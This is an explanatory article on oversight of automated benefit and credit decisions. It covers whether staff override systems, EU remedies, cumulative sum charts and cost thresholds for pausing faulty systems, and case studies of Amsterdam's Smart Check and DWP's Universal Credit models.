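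Sargeant would prefer a right to reasons for every refused loan, whether a person or a machine made the decision, as in US credit law. This would avoid arguments about how much human involvement is meaningful. The EU may also loosen its own rule. A note from the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, reports that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect.

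### Whether people override the computer

Overrides and reviews work only if staff notice mistakes and feel free to correct them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany chose between applicants with recommendations from an AI system. They followed a fair system and a discriminatory one equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

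Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the system.

The applicants were not real, and spotting bias across many decisions is harder than spotting a wrong date of birth in one. But the result is a problem for a law that relies on individual overrides. If professionals are as likely to follow bad advice as good advice, replacing the bad system does more good than adding another person to check it.

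Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. Staff may also stay silent because they fear the consequences of overruling a system that turns out to be right. A bank employee who approves a loan against the system's advice may have to explain a default, but nobody will ask why the employee refused a customer who would have repaid.

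Züger and colleagues give a more favourable picture of consumer lending in Germany. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. They describe the usual procedure as a traffic light:

| Light | What it means | What staff normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Good creditworthiness | Approve the loan |
| Yellow | The system has no clear recommendation | Send the case to a risk analyst, who reviews it individually |
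| Red | Poor creditworthiness | Reject the application |

Staff could also depart from the recommendation or bypass the system. One interviewee described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the system assessed him as having no income. Another recalled a colleague arranging a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Online application forms often have no space to explain such circumstances, so an applicant who never speaks to an employee may not get this help.

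Human judgement also led to worse decisions. An adviser complained that colleagues sometimes turned down a sound business customer because another company in the same sector had once defaulted.

These interviews show that lenders have a procedure for unusual cases, but not how often it changes a decision. Bank employees also have a reason to emphasise their own role. An override rate would be more informative, especially if the lender recorded what happened to the loans its staff approved against the system's recommendation.

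The traffic light is also limited because it sends only uncertain cases to a person for individual review, and a faulty system can misclassify a case without marking it as uncertain. Suppose 100 applicants would normally get a yellow light, but a coding error lowers everyone's score slightly and 20 of them get a red light instead. Because of the error, those 20 lose the review they would have had.

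Interviewees told Züger and colleagues that the banks' own systems followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The AI Act may therefore not cover these systems, even if it covers an outside credit score they use.

Organisations can test whether their staff catch a system's errors before relying on them to do so. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately makes wrong proposals in a test environment. In its aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official should notice and correct it. If an agency plants 50 errors and its officials catch only 15, it should not count on them to catch real ones. Even a good result may overstate how many errors officials would catch in practice, because those who know they are being tested will probably look more carefully than on a busy working day.

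### Reopening a case and halting a system

EU law offers several ways to intervene, and they differ mainly in how many people they reach.

| Measure | Who can use it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Override, AI Act Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system | One decision |
| Human intervention, GDPR Article 22 | The person affected | One decision |
| Review, Consumer Credit Directive | The loan applicant | One decision |
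| Stop button, AI Act Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system | All decisions from then on |
| Suspension of use, AI Act Article 26 | The agency or lender | All decisions from then on |
| Disabling or withdrawal, AI Act Article 20 | The provider | Every agency or lender that uses the system |
| Temporary or permanent ban on processing, GDPR Article 58 | A data protection authority | All processing covered by the order |

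A person harmed by an automated decision can use only measures that affect that one decision. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 80 people a month and one in 20 of them asks for a review. If the reviewer corrects all four of those decisions, the other 76 people still don't get their loans. The lender has complied with every request, but it wrongly refuses another 80 people the next month.

Halting the system would protect those 80, but the AI Act's duties to correct or disable a system do not require a review of the decisions it has already made. An agency that disabled a faulty model the day after discovering the fault could comply fully and still leave thousands of past denials in place, unless national law or a court required it to reopen them.

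Comparing reviews could still help to trigger a halt. Four corrected refusals in a month may be chance, but if all four applicants were on parental leave, the lender has found a fault it can test for. The lender could then hardly deny having reason to believe that its system put people's rights at risk. An agency or lender should therefore send the result of every review to whoever can stop the system, with the reason for any correction and the version of the model.

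Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved consumer organisations can also ask a court to make a business stop a practice that breaks consumer law, and they can seek compensation for the people affected. The laws they can enforce include the GDPR, the AI Act and the rules on consumer credit. This comes closest to giving refused borrowers a way to halt a system themselves. But the directive applies only to businesses, so people refused a benefit by a public authority have to rely on national courts and regulators.

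## Choosing a threshold for slow and scattered errors

To set a trip threshold for denials, a benefit agency has to decide what to measure, how much evidence to wait for and how sure it must be of a fault before it pauses automated decisions. Appeals and complaints are easy to count, but they can fail to reveal even a doubling of the error rate. An agency that rechecks 200 randomly chosen denials a week can detect such a doubling in three to four weeks. Whether it should then pause depends on how much harm the pause would do, which differs between terminations, new claims and loans.

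### Signals of a rising error rate

The invented office issues 10,000 denials a week, and 3% of them are wrong. Suppose that 5% of wrongly denied people appeal, and that 2% of correctly denied people also appeal because they believe they were entitled. A fault then doubles the error rate to 6%.

| Each week | 3% wrong | 6% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly denied | 300 | 600 |
| Appeals from people wrongly denied | 15 | 30 |
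| Appeals from people correctly denied | 194 | 188 |
| All appeals | 209 | 218 |

The office receives nine more appeals a week, a rise of 4%. Chance alone would move the weekly total by 14 or more in about one week in three, so nobody would notice the increase.

The share of appeals that succeed is more informative. If the appeal body decides every case correctly, that share rises from 7% to 14%. But if the first appeal decisions take 12 weeks, the office will have wrongly denied 7,200 people before it sees any change. The office can also keep the share low by conceding strong appeals before the appeal body decides them, without correcting anything else.

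| Signal | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of appeals | Weeks | People who never got the letter, did not understand it or gave up |
| Share of appeals that succeed | Months | The same people, and cases the agency settles early |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | People who blame themselves, and faults that affect too few people to change the total |
| Staff reports | Days | Faults that look correct in an individual file |
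| Random audits | One to two weeks | Errors in data that the auditors also rely on |

Staff reports can be the fastest signal. In New Zealand, an employee asked about the winter payments after two days. If a single report leads a lawyer to confirm that a rule contradicts the law, the agency has enough reason to stop applying it.

A random audit is the only one of these signals that does not depend on somebody noticing a problem. The office picks denials at random, and staff decide each one again using other evidence, such as payslips. If a recheck takes 40 minutes, 200 rechecks a week take 133 hours, the work of three to four full-time employees. The sample has to include people who lost a benefit for not returning a form, since many of them will not appeal.

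### The cumulative sum chart

If 3% of denials are wrong, a weekly audit of 200 will find six errors on average, but chance alone will produce ten or more in about one week in 12. If the office stops the system only when an audit finds at least 15 errors, it will rarely stop while the error rate is still 3%. But even if the error rate doubles, the audit will find fewer than 15 errors in nearly four weeks out of five.

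A cumulative sum chart, which engineers use to monitor production lines, combines the evidence from several weeks. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* lists an international standard for the method that covers counts as well as measurements. After each audit, the office updates a running score:

S = max(0, previous S + errors found − k)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. The office chooses *k* so that *S* tends to fall when the error rate is normal (3%) and rise when it has doubled (6%). The best *k* is the error count that is equally likely at both rates. If the office expects six errors at 3% and 12 at 6%, *k* is (12 − 6) / ln(12/6), or about 8.7.

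Suppose h is 10 and the fault begins in week 4.

| Week | Errors found | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 8.7, below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 + 9 − 8.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.3 + 6 − 8.7, below zero | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 0 + 13 − 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.3 + 10 − 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 5.6 + 14 − 8.7 | 10.9, alarm |

No single week reached 15 errors, but three high counts in a row were enough.

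The score S is reset to zero whenever it would go negative, because a negative sum only means that recent results look normal (Bourazas 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Without this reset, S would fall by about 2.7 in an average week, or about 140 in a year. A fault that began then would raise S by only 3.3 a week, so S would take about 42 weeks to get back to zero.

If the error rate doubles, the alarm comes after three to four weeks on average. In that time the office wrongly denies 1,800 to 2,400 people, half of them because of the fault. If the auditors take another week to finish their rechecks, the office wrongly denies another 600.

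A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a textbook setting that gives one false alarm every 465 samples on average, or about one every nine years with weekly checks. The approximate figures for the invented office are as follows.

| Limit h | Delay if the error rate doubles to 6% | Time between alarms if it stays at 3% | Time between alarms if it is 4% |
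|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 15 weeks |
| 10 | 3 to 4 weeks | More than a century | 1 year |
| 15 | 5 weeks | Thousands of years | 3 years |

An office seldom knows its normal error rate to within a percentage point. A limit of 5 looks attractive if the rate is 3%, but if it is actually 4%, the office would get an alarm every few months. Raising the limit to 10 avoids most of these alarms, but the office then takes about a week and a half longer to detect a doubled error rate, and wrongly denies another 900 people in that time.

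The chart is slow to detect a fault that hits a small group hard. Suppose 100 people a week fall into a particular category, such as the former SSI recipients whom Tennessee's system failed to identify, and the office wrongly denies all of them. The overall error rate rises only from 3% to about 4%, and with a limit of 10 the alarm takes about a year. By then the office has wrongly denied more than 5,000 people in that category. If it had audited ten of them separately, it would have found ten errors in the first week.

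But the office cannot watch every group this closely. With 20 separate charts that each give a false alarm once in four years, it would have five false alarms a year. It should therefore concentrate on the groups affected by a recent change in the rules, software or data.

### How sure an agency must be before it pauses

SAS, a statistical software company, describes three ways to choose *h* and *k*. Two are based on how often the chart should give an alarm or make an error, and the third, economic design, is based on costs. An agency can use costs in the same way to decide when to pause.

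Let p be the probability that the system is faulty. Lp is the cost of pausing a sound system, and Lc is the harm of running a faulty one. If the agency pauses, it expects to lose (1 − p) × Lp, because the pause is a mistake only if the system was sound. If it carries on, it expects to lose p × Lc. It should pause when the second amount is larger, which is when

p > Lp / (Lp + Lc)

If running a faulty system does four times as much harm as pausing a sound one, the threshold for pausing is a probability of fault of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. An agency that pauses at exactly 20% is right to do so, even though it will find no fault four times out of five.

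The office can use the chart to work out the probability of a fault. An audit error is twice as likely when the error rate is 6% as when it is 3%, and with *k* at 8.7, each point of S doubles the odds of a fault. Suppose the office thinks a software update has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, which is odds of 1 to 99. For the probability to reach 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the odds have to rise about 25-fold. That takes between four and five doublings, so the office should pause when S reaches about 5. If nothing has changed for years and the office had put the chance of a fault at 1 in 4,000, it should wait until S reaches 10. This calculation assumes that the error rate is either 3% or 6% and that any fault began when S last left zero.

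### Terminations, new claims and loans

The agency also has to estimate the two costs. A pause usually costs about the same whether or not there is a fault, so the agency has to subtract that cost from the harm the pause prevents. The formula then becomes the cost of the pause divided by the harm of the fault.

Suppose the agency counts each dollar an eligible household goes without as five dollars of public money. The households that dropped out in the study of SNAP renewals lost $600 on average, so each wrongful denial would count as $3,000. A fault that wrongly denies 300 more people a week would then do $900,000 of harm each week.

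The lender in the credit example would earn $330,000 less a month with its older scorecard. Suppose a fault makes its current model refuse an extra 300 creditworthy people a month, each of whom would have earned the lender $500.

| Decision and type of pause | Cost of the pause | Harm of the fault | Pause if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 terminations, for a week | $500,000 | $900,000 | 56% |
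| Only the 2,000 terminations under a changed rule | $100,000 | $900,000 | 11% |
| New claims, with nobody paid | $1.2 million | $900,000 | Never |
| New claims, with provisional payments | $200,000 | $900,000 | 22% |
| Loans, counting only the lender's profit | $330,000 | $150,000 | Never |
| Loans, also counting $3,000 for each person wrongly refused | $510,000 | $1.05 million | 49% |

When the office pauses terminations, it pays each person another $50, and almost none of them are entitled to it. If the office can tell that all the extra errors come from one changed rule, it can pause only the terminations made under that rule and act on much weaker evidence.

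Halting new claims without a fallback does more harm than the fault, even if the agency is certain the fault exists. If 6,000 of 10,000 claimants are eligible, a halt makes each of those 6,000 wait a week for $50. The delay counts as a loss of $250 per person, or $200 after back pay. Provisional payments remove most of this loss, because the agency then loses only the $50 it pays to each of the 4,000 ineligible claimants.

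A lender that considers only its own profit would never switch, because the customers it wrongly refuses bear most of the loss. The last row includes those customers' losses. It also adds $180,000 to the cost of the pause, for the 60 creditworthy people a month whom the older scorecard refuses but a sound model would accept. A lender has little reason to use this threshold unless a regulator requires it.

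One objection is that nobody can price an eviction or a missed operation. The multiplier of five is invented, and a manager who dislikes pauses could set it to one. A moral objection is that a person's legal entitlement should not depend on how it compares with administrative savings.

However, an agency that refuses to put a dollar value on the harm of a wrongful denial still acts on one. If it sees a 50% probability of a fault and keeps making the 2,000 terminations, it behaves as if each wrongful denial did less than about $670 of harm, hardly more than the money the household loses. Writing down the value lets other people dispute it. The agency can also try several values. If it values the harm at one to ten times the money lost, the threshold for the 2,000 terminations ranges from 56% to 6%. A 70% probability of a fault therefore justifies a pause at any of these values, but whether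 a 20% probability does depends on the value chosen.

The moral objection is stronger when the agency knows its decisions are unlawful. By March 2024, for example, the Australian employment department had draft legal advice that made it almost certain its decisions were unlawful. The formula is for cases where an agency does not yet know whether it is doing wrong, and the agency should not use the formula as an excuse to continue once it knows.

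### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check for selecting welfare applications to investigate, and stopped after finding that it did not work well enough. Staff already sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

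The model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about an application, such as the applicant's income, assets and housing. These did not include nationality or gender, though other details can act as proxies for them. A score above 0.56 meant that the application deserved investigation. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the individual inputs.

*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, lists three human steps that followed a flag. One employee checked whether the application really needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

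The city trained the model on past investigations, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that its employees had applied this label subjectively.

The result of the city's test for bias depended on the measure it chose. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model.

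| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Applicants the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Applicants it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Applicants needing no investigation whom it flags anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant is more often a mistake. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

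No adjustment can equalise all of these measures if the groups really differ in how many applications need investigation. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10% need investigation in the first group and 20% in the second. A model flags 80% of these in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In the first group it flags 80 applications rightly and 90 wrongly, so 53% of its flags are mistakes. In the second it flags 160 rightly and 80 wrongly, so 33% are mistakes. The false discovery rates therefore differ by 20 percentage points even though the false positive rate is 10% in both groups.

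The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Overall it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, though the caseworkers also wrongly investigated women more often than men.

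The city then changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from others, and it did the reverse for the rest. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

In mid-2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications for about three months. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, while the register gives April to July. The results were poor:

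- The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.
- It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.
- The city carried out more investigations, not fewer.
- Investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem.

Investigations probably rose because the training data contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than real life, which made a cut-off score of 0.56 too low. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias was harder to explain.

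A gap between the numbers of women and men wrongly flagged in a pilot may be partly due to chance. If a pilot covered 600 women and 600 men, and each person had the same 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, the two numbers would still differ by 12 or more about one time in four. An agency that sets a limit for bias in advance therefore also has to state how many cases it will count before applying the limit.

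The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, after five years and hundreds of thousands of euros. It also mentions growing political pressure and sharp criticism from a council of welfare recipients whom the city had consulted, so the test results were not the only reason the project ended.

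Amsterdam had stated its aims before the pilot, but neither its register entry nor Lighthouse Reports' account gives a figure at which the city would stop the pilot. The most useful safeguard was that the pilot had an end date, after which the city had said it would decide whether the new method was better. This made stopping the automation the default, because officials had to justify continuing it and nobody had to prove serious harm to end it. It is hard to justify continuing with a model that saves no work and may be biased.

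The pilot was also flawed because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If caseworkers had still screened a random tenth of applications, the city could have seen whether the biases came from the model or from a change in who was applying.

### The British trial of a model for selecting reviews

In November 2026, DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which Universal Credit claims to check in its Targeted Case Reviews. In these reviews, staff examine whether an existing claim is correct. Millions of people will go through one of these reviews in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). In December 2024, a minister had told an MP that DWP did not use algorithms to select these cases (answer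 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024).

A reasonable argument for the model is that it could reduce the number of people reviewed whose payments are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab finding that only 21% of reviews uncover a payment error. At that rate, DWP has to review about 3,760 people whose payments are correct to find 1,000 errors. If a model raised the rate to 30%, that number would fall to about 2,330.

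DWP does not appear to have published any conditions for ending the trial. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected, but IBTimes UK gives no figure for the expected performance. An MP had asked in October how many claims AI models referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff upheld and how the rates differed between groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no rates and replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even if DWP uses a model to select claims for review.

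DWP says it has to keep some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters cannot evade them. It could still publish a condition for ending the trial without helping fraudsters. For example, it could commit to dropping the model unless the reviews the model selects find errors more often than reviews selected at random. With 1,000 reviews in each group, a difference of four percentage points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

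DWP's record with an earlier model is a reason to want such a commitment. Since 2021, it has used machine learning to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes two good safeguards. DWP mixes some randomly chosen requests with the flagged ones, and the employee who checks a request does not know which kind it is. This lets DWP compare flagged requests with random ones, a comparison that Amsterdam lacked. The model found fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection.

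In the assessment, DWP compared each group's rate with the largest group's and called the difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25. By that test, Amsterdam's 22% gap between women and men would not have been notable. DWP found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to reject their requests. It also flagged some older groups more often, even though those flags were less often correct. DWP concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and decided to retrain it but keep using it in the meantime.

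That decision may have been sensible, because a person checks every flagged request and the median delay for people who then get their advance is one day. But the range only determined how DWP described a disparity, and no result would have stopped the model automatically. DWP was also able to test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's equality questions.

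The savings were also small. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. DWP did not say whether it had spent less than that on the model. Outsiders can check little of this, because DWP blacked out 17 fields of the model's public transparency record. The IMA, a watchdog for citizens' rights, discussed the model with DWP but could not publish the details because they were classified (IMA, 2026).

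In October 2026, the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* recommended that DWP give staff clearer guidance on how much risk they may take with new ideas, and that it share lessons from projects it had dropped. Publishing the conditions for ending a trial would help with both, because staff would know the limits in advance and could later say which condition had ended the project.

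### Steps between running and stopping

An agency can respond to an alarm by taking precautions without halting everything. By the same formula, a cheap precaution needs very little evidence of a fault to justify it. If the invented office pays its auditors $40 an hour, rechecking another 200 denials costs about $5,300. If the recheck would reveal a fault one week sooner, it would prevent $900,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.6%.

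The office could tie its steps for terminations to the chart.

| Trigger | What the office does | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| S above 3 | Doubles the audit and postpones any expansion or software change | Nothing |
| S above 5 | Has staff check every termination in the suspected group before it takes effect | Payments continue until the check |
| S above 10, or a confirmed legal error | Pauses all terminations | Payments continue |
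| Fault corrected | Restarts one group at a time and begins a look-back | People wrongly denied get their money back |

The first trigger would go off by chance about once a year, which is acceptable because the response takes little work. For new claims, the office would pay claimants provisionally at the second and third steps. A lender could begin by sending applicants near the cut-off to loan officers.

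DWP has used several measures of this kind. BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that, after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, DWP stopped suspending payments while officials checked risky claims, though it continued to flag them. This removed most of the harm from wrong flags while keeping most of the benefit of correct ones. Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us told Big Issue that the change was a positive step but he was still concerned about the pressure on claimants to respond quickly to investigators.

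An agency can also begin with a small group, but this protects people only if it checks the results of each stage before expanding. On 26 October 2026, DWP began asking banks to look for signs that benefit recipients' accounts break the eligibility rules, for instance because they hold too much money. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* reports that DWP will first assess data quality and the effects on customers. HMRC also started small with its travel data, but expanded before it knew how its first cases had ended.

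Middle steps carry a similar risk, because managers can stay at one indefinitely while they investigate. Each step therefore needs a time limit. For example, if staff have not explained an alarm within two weeks of S passing 5, the office could move to a full pause unless a senior official gives written reasons not to.

Once the office has paused all terminations, it has no new ones to audit, so S does not change. The office can get new evidence by letting the system keep proposing terminations without carrying them out, and having auditors check 200 of the proposals a week. Nobody loses a payment during this test. If the auditors find about six errors a week again after the repair, the office has a reason to restart terminations. If they still find 12, the repair has not worked.
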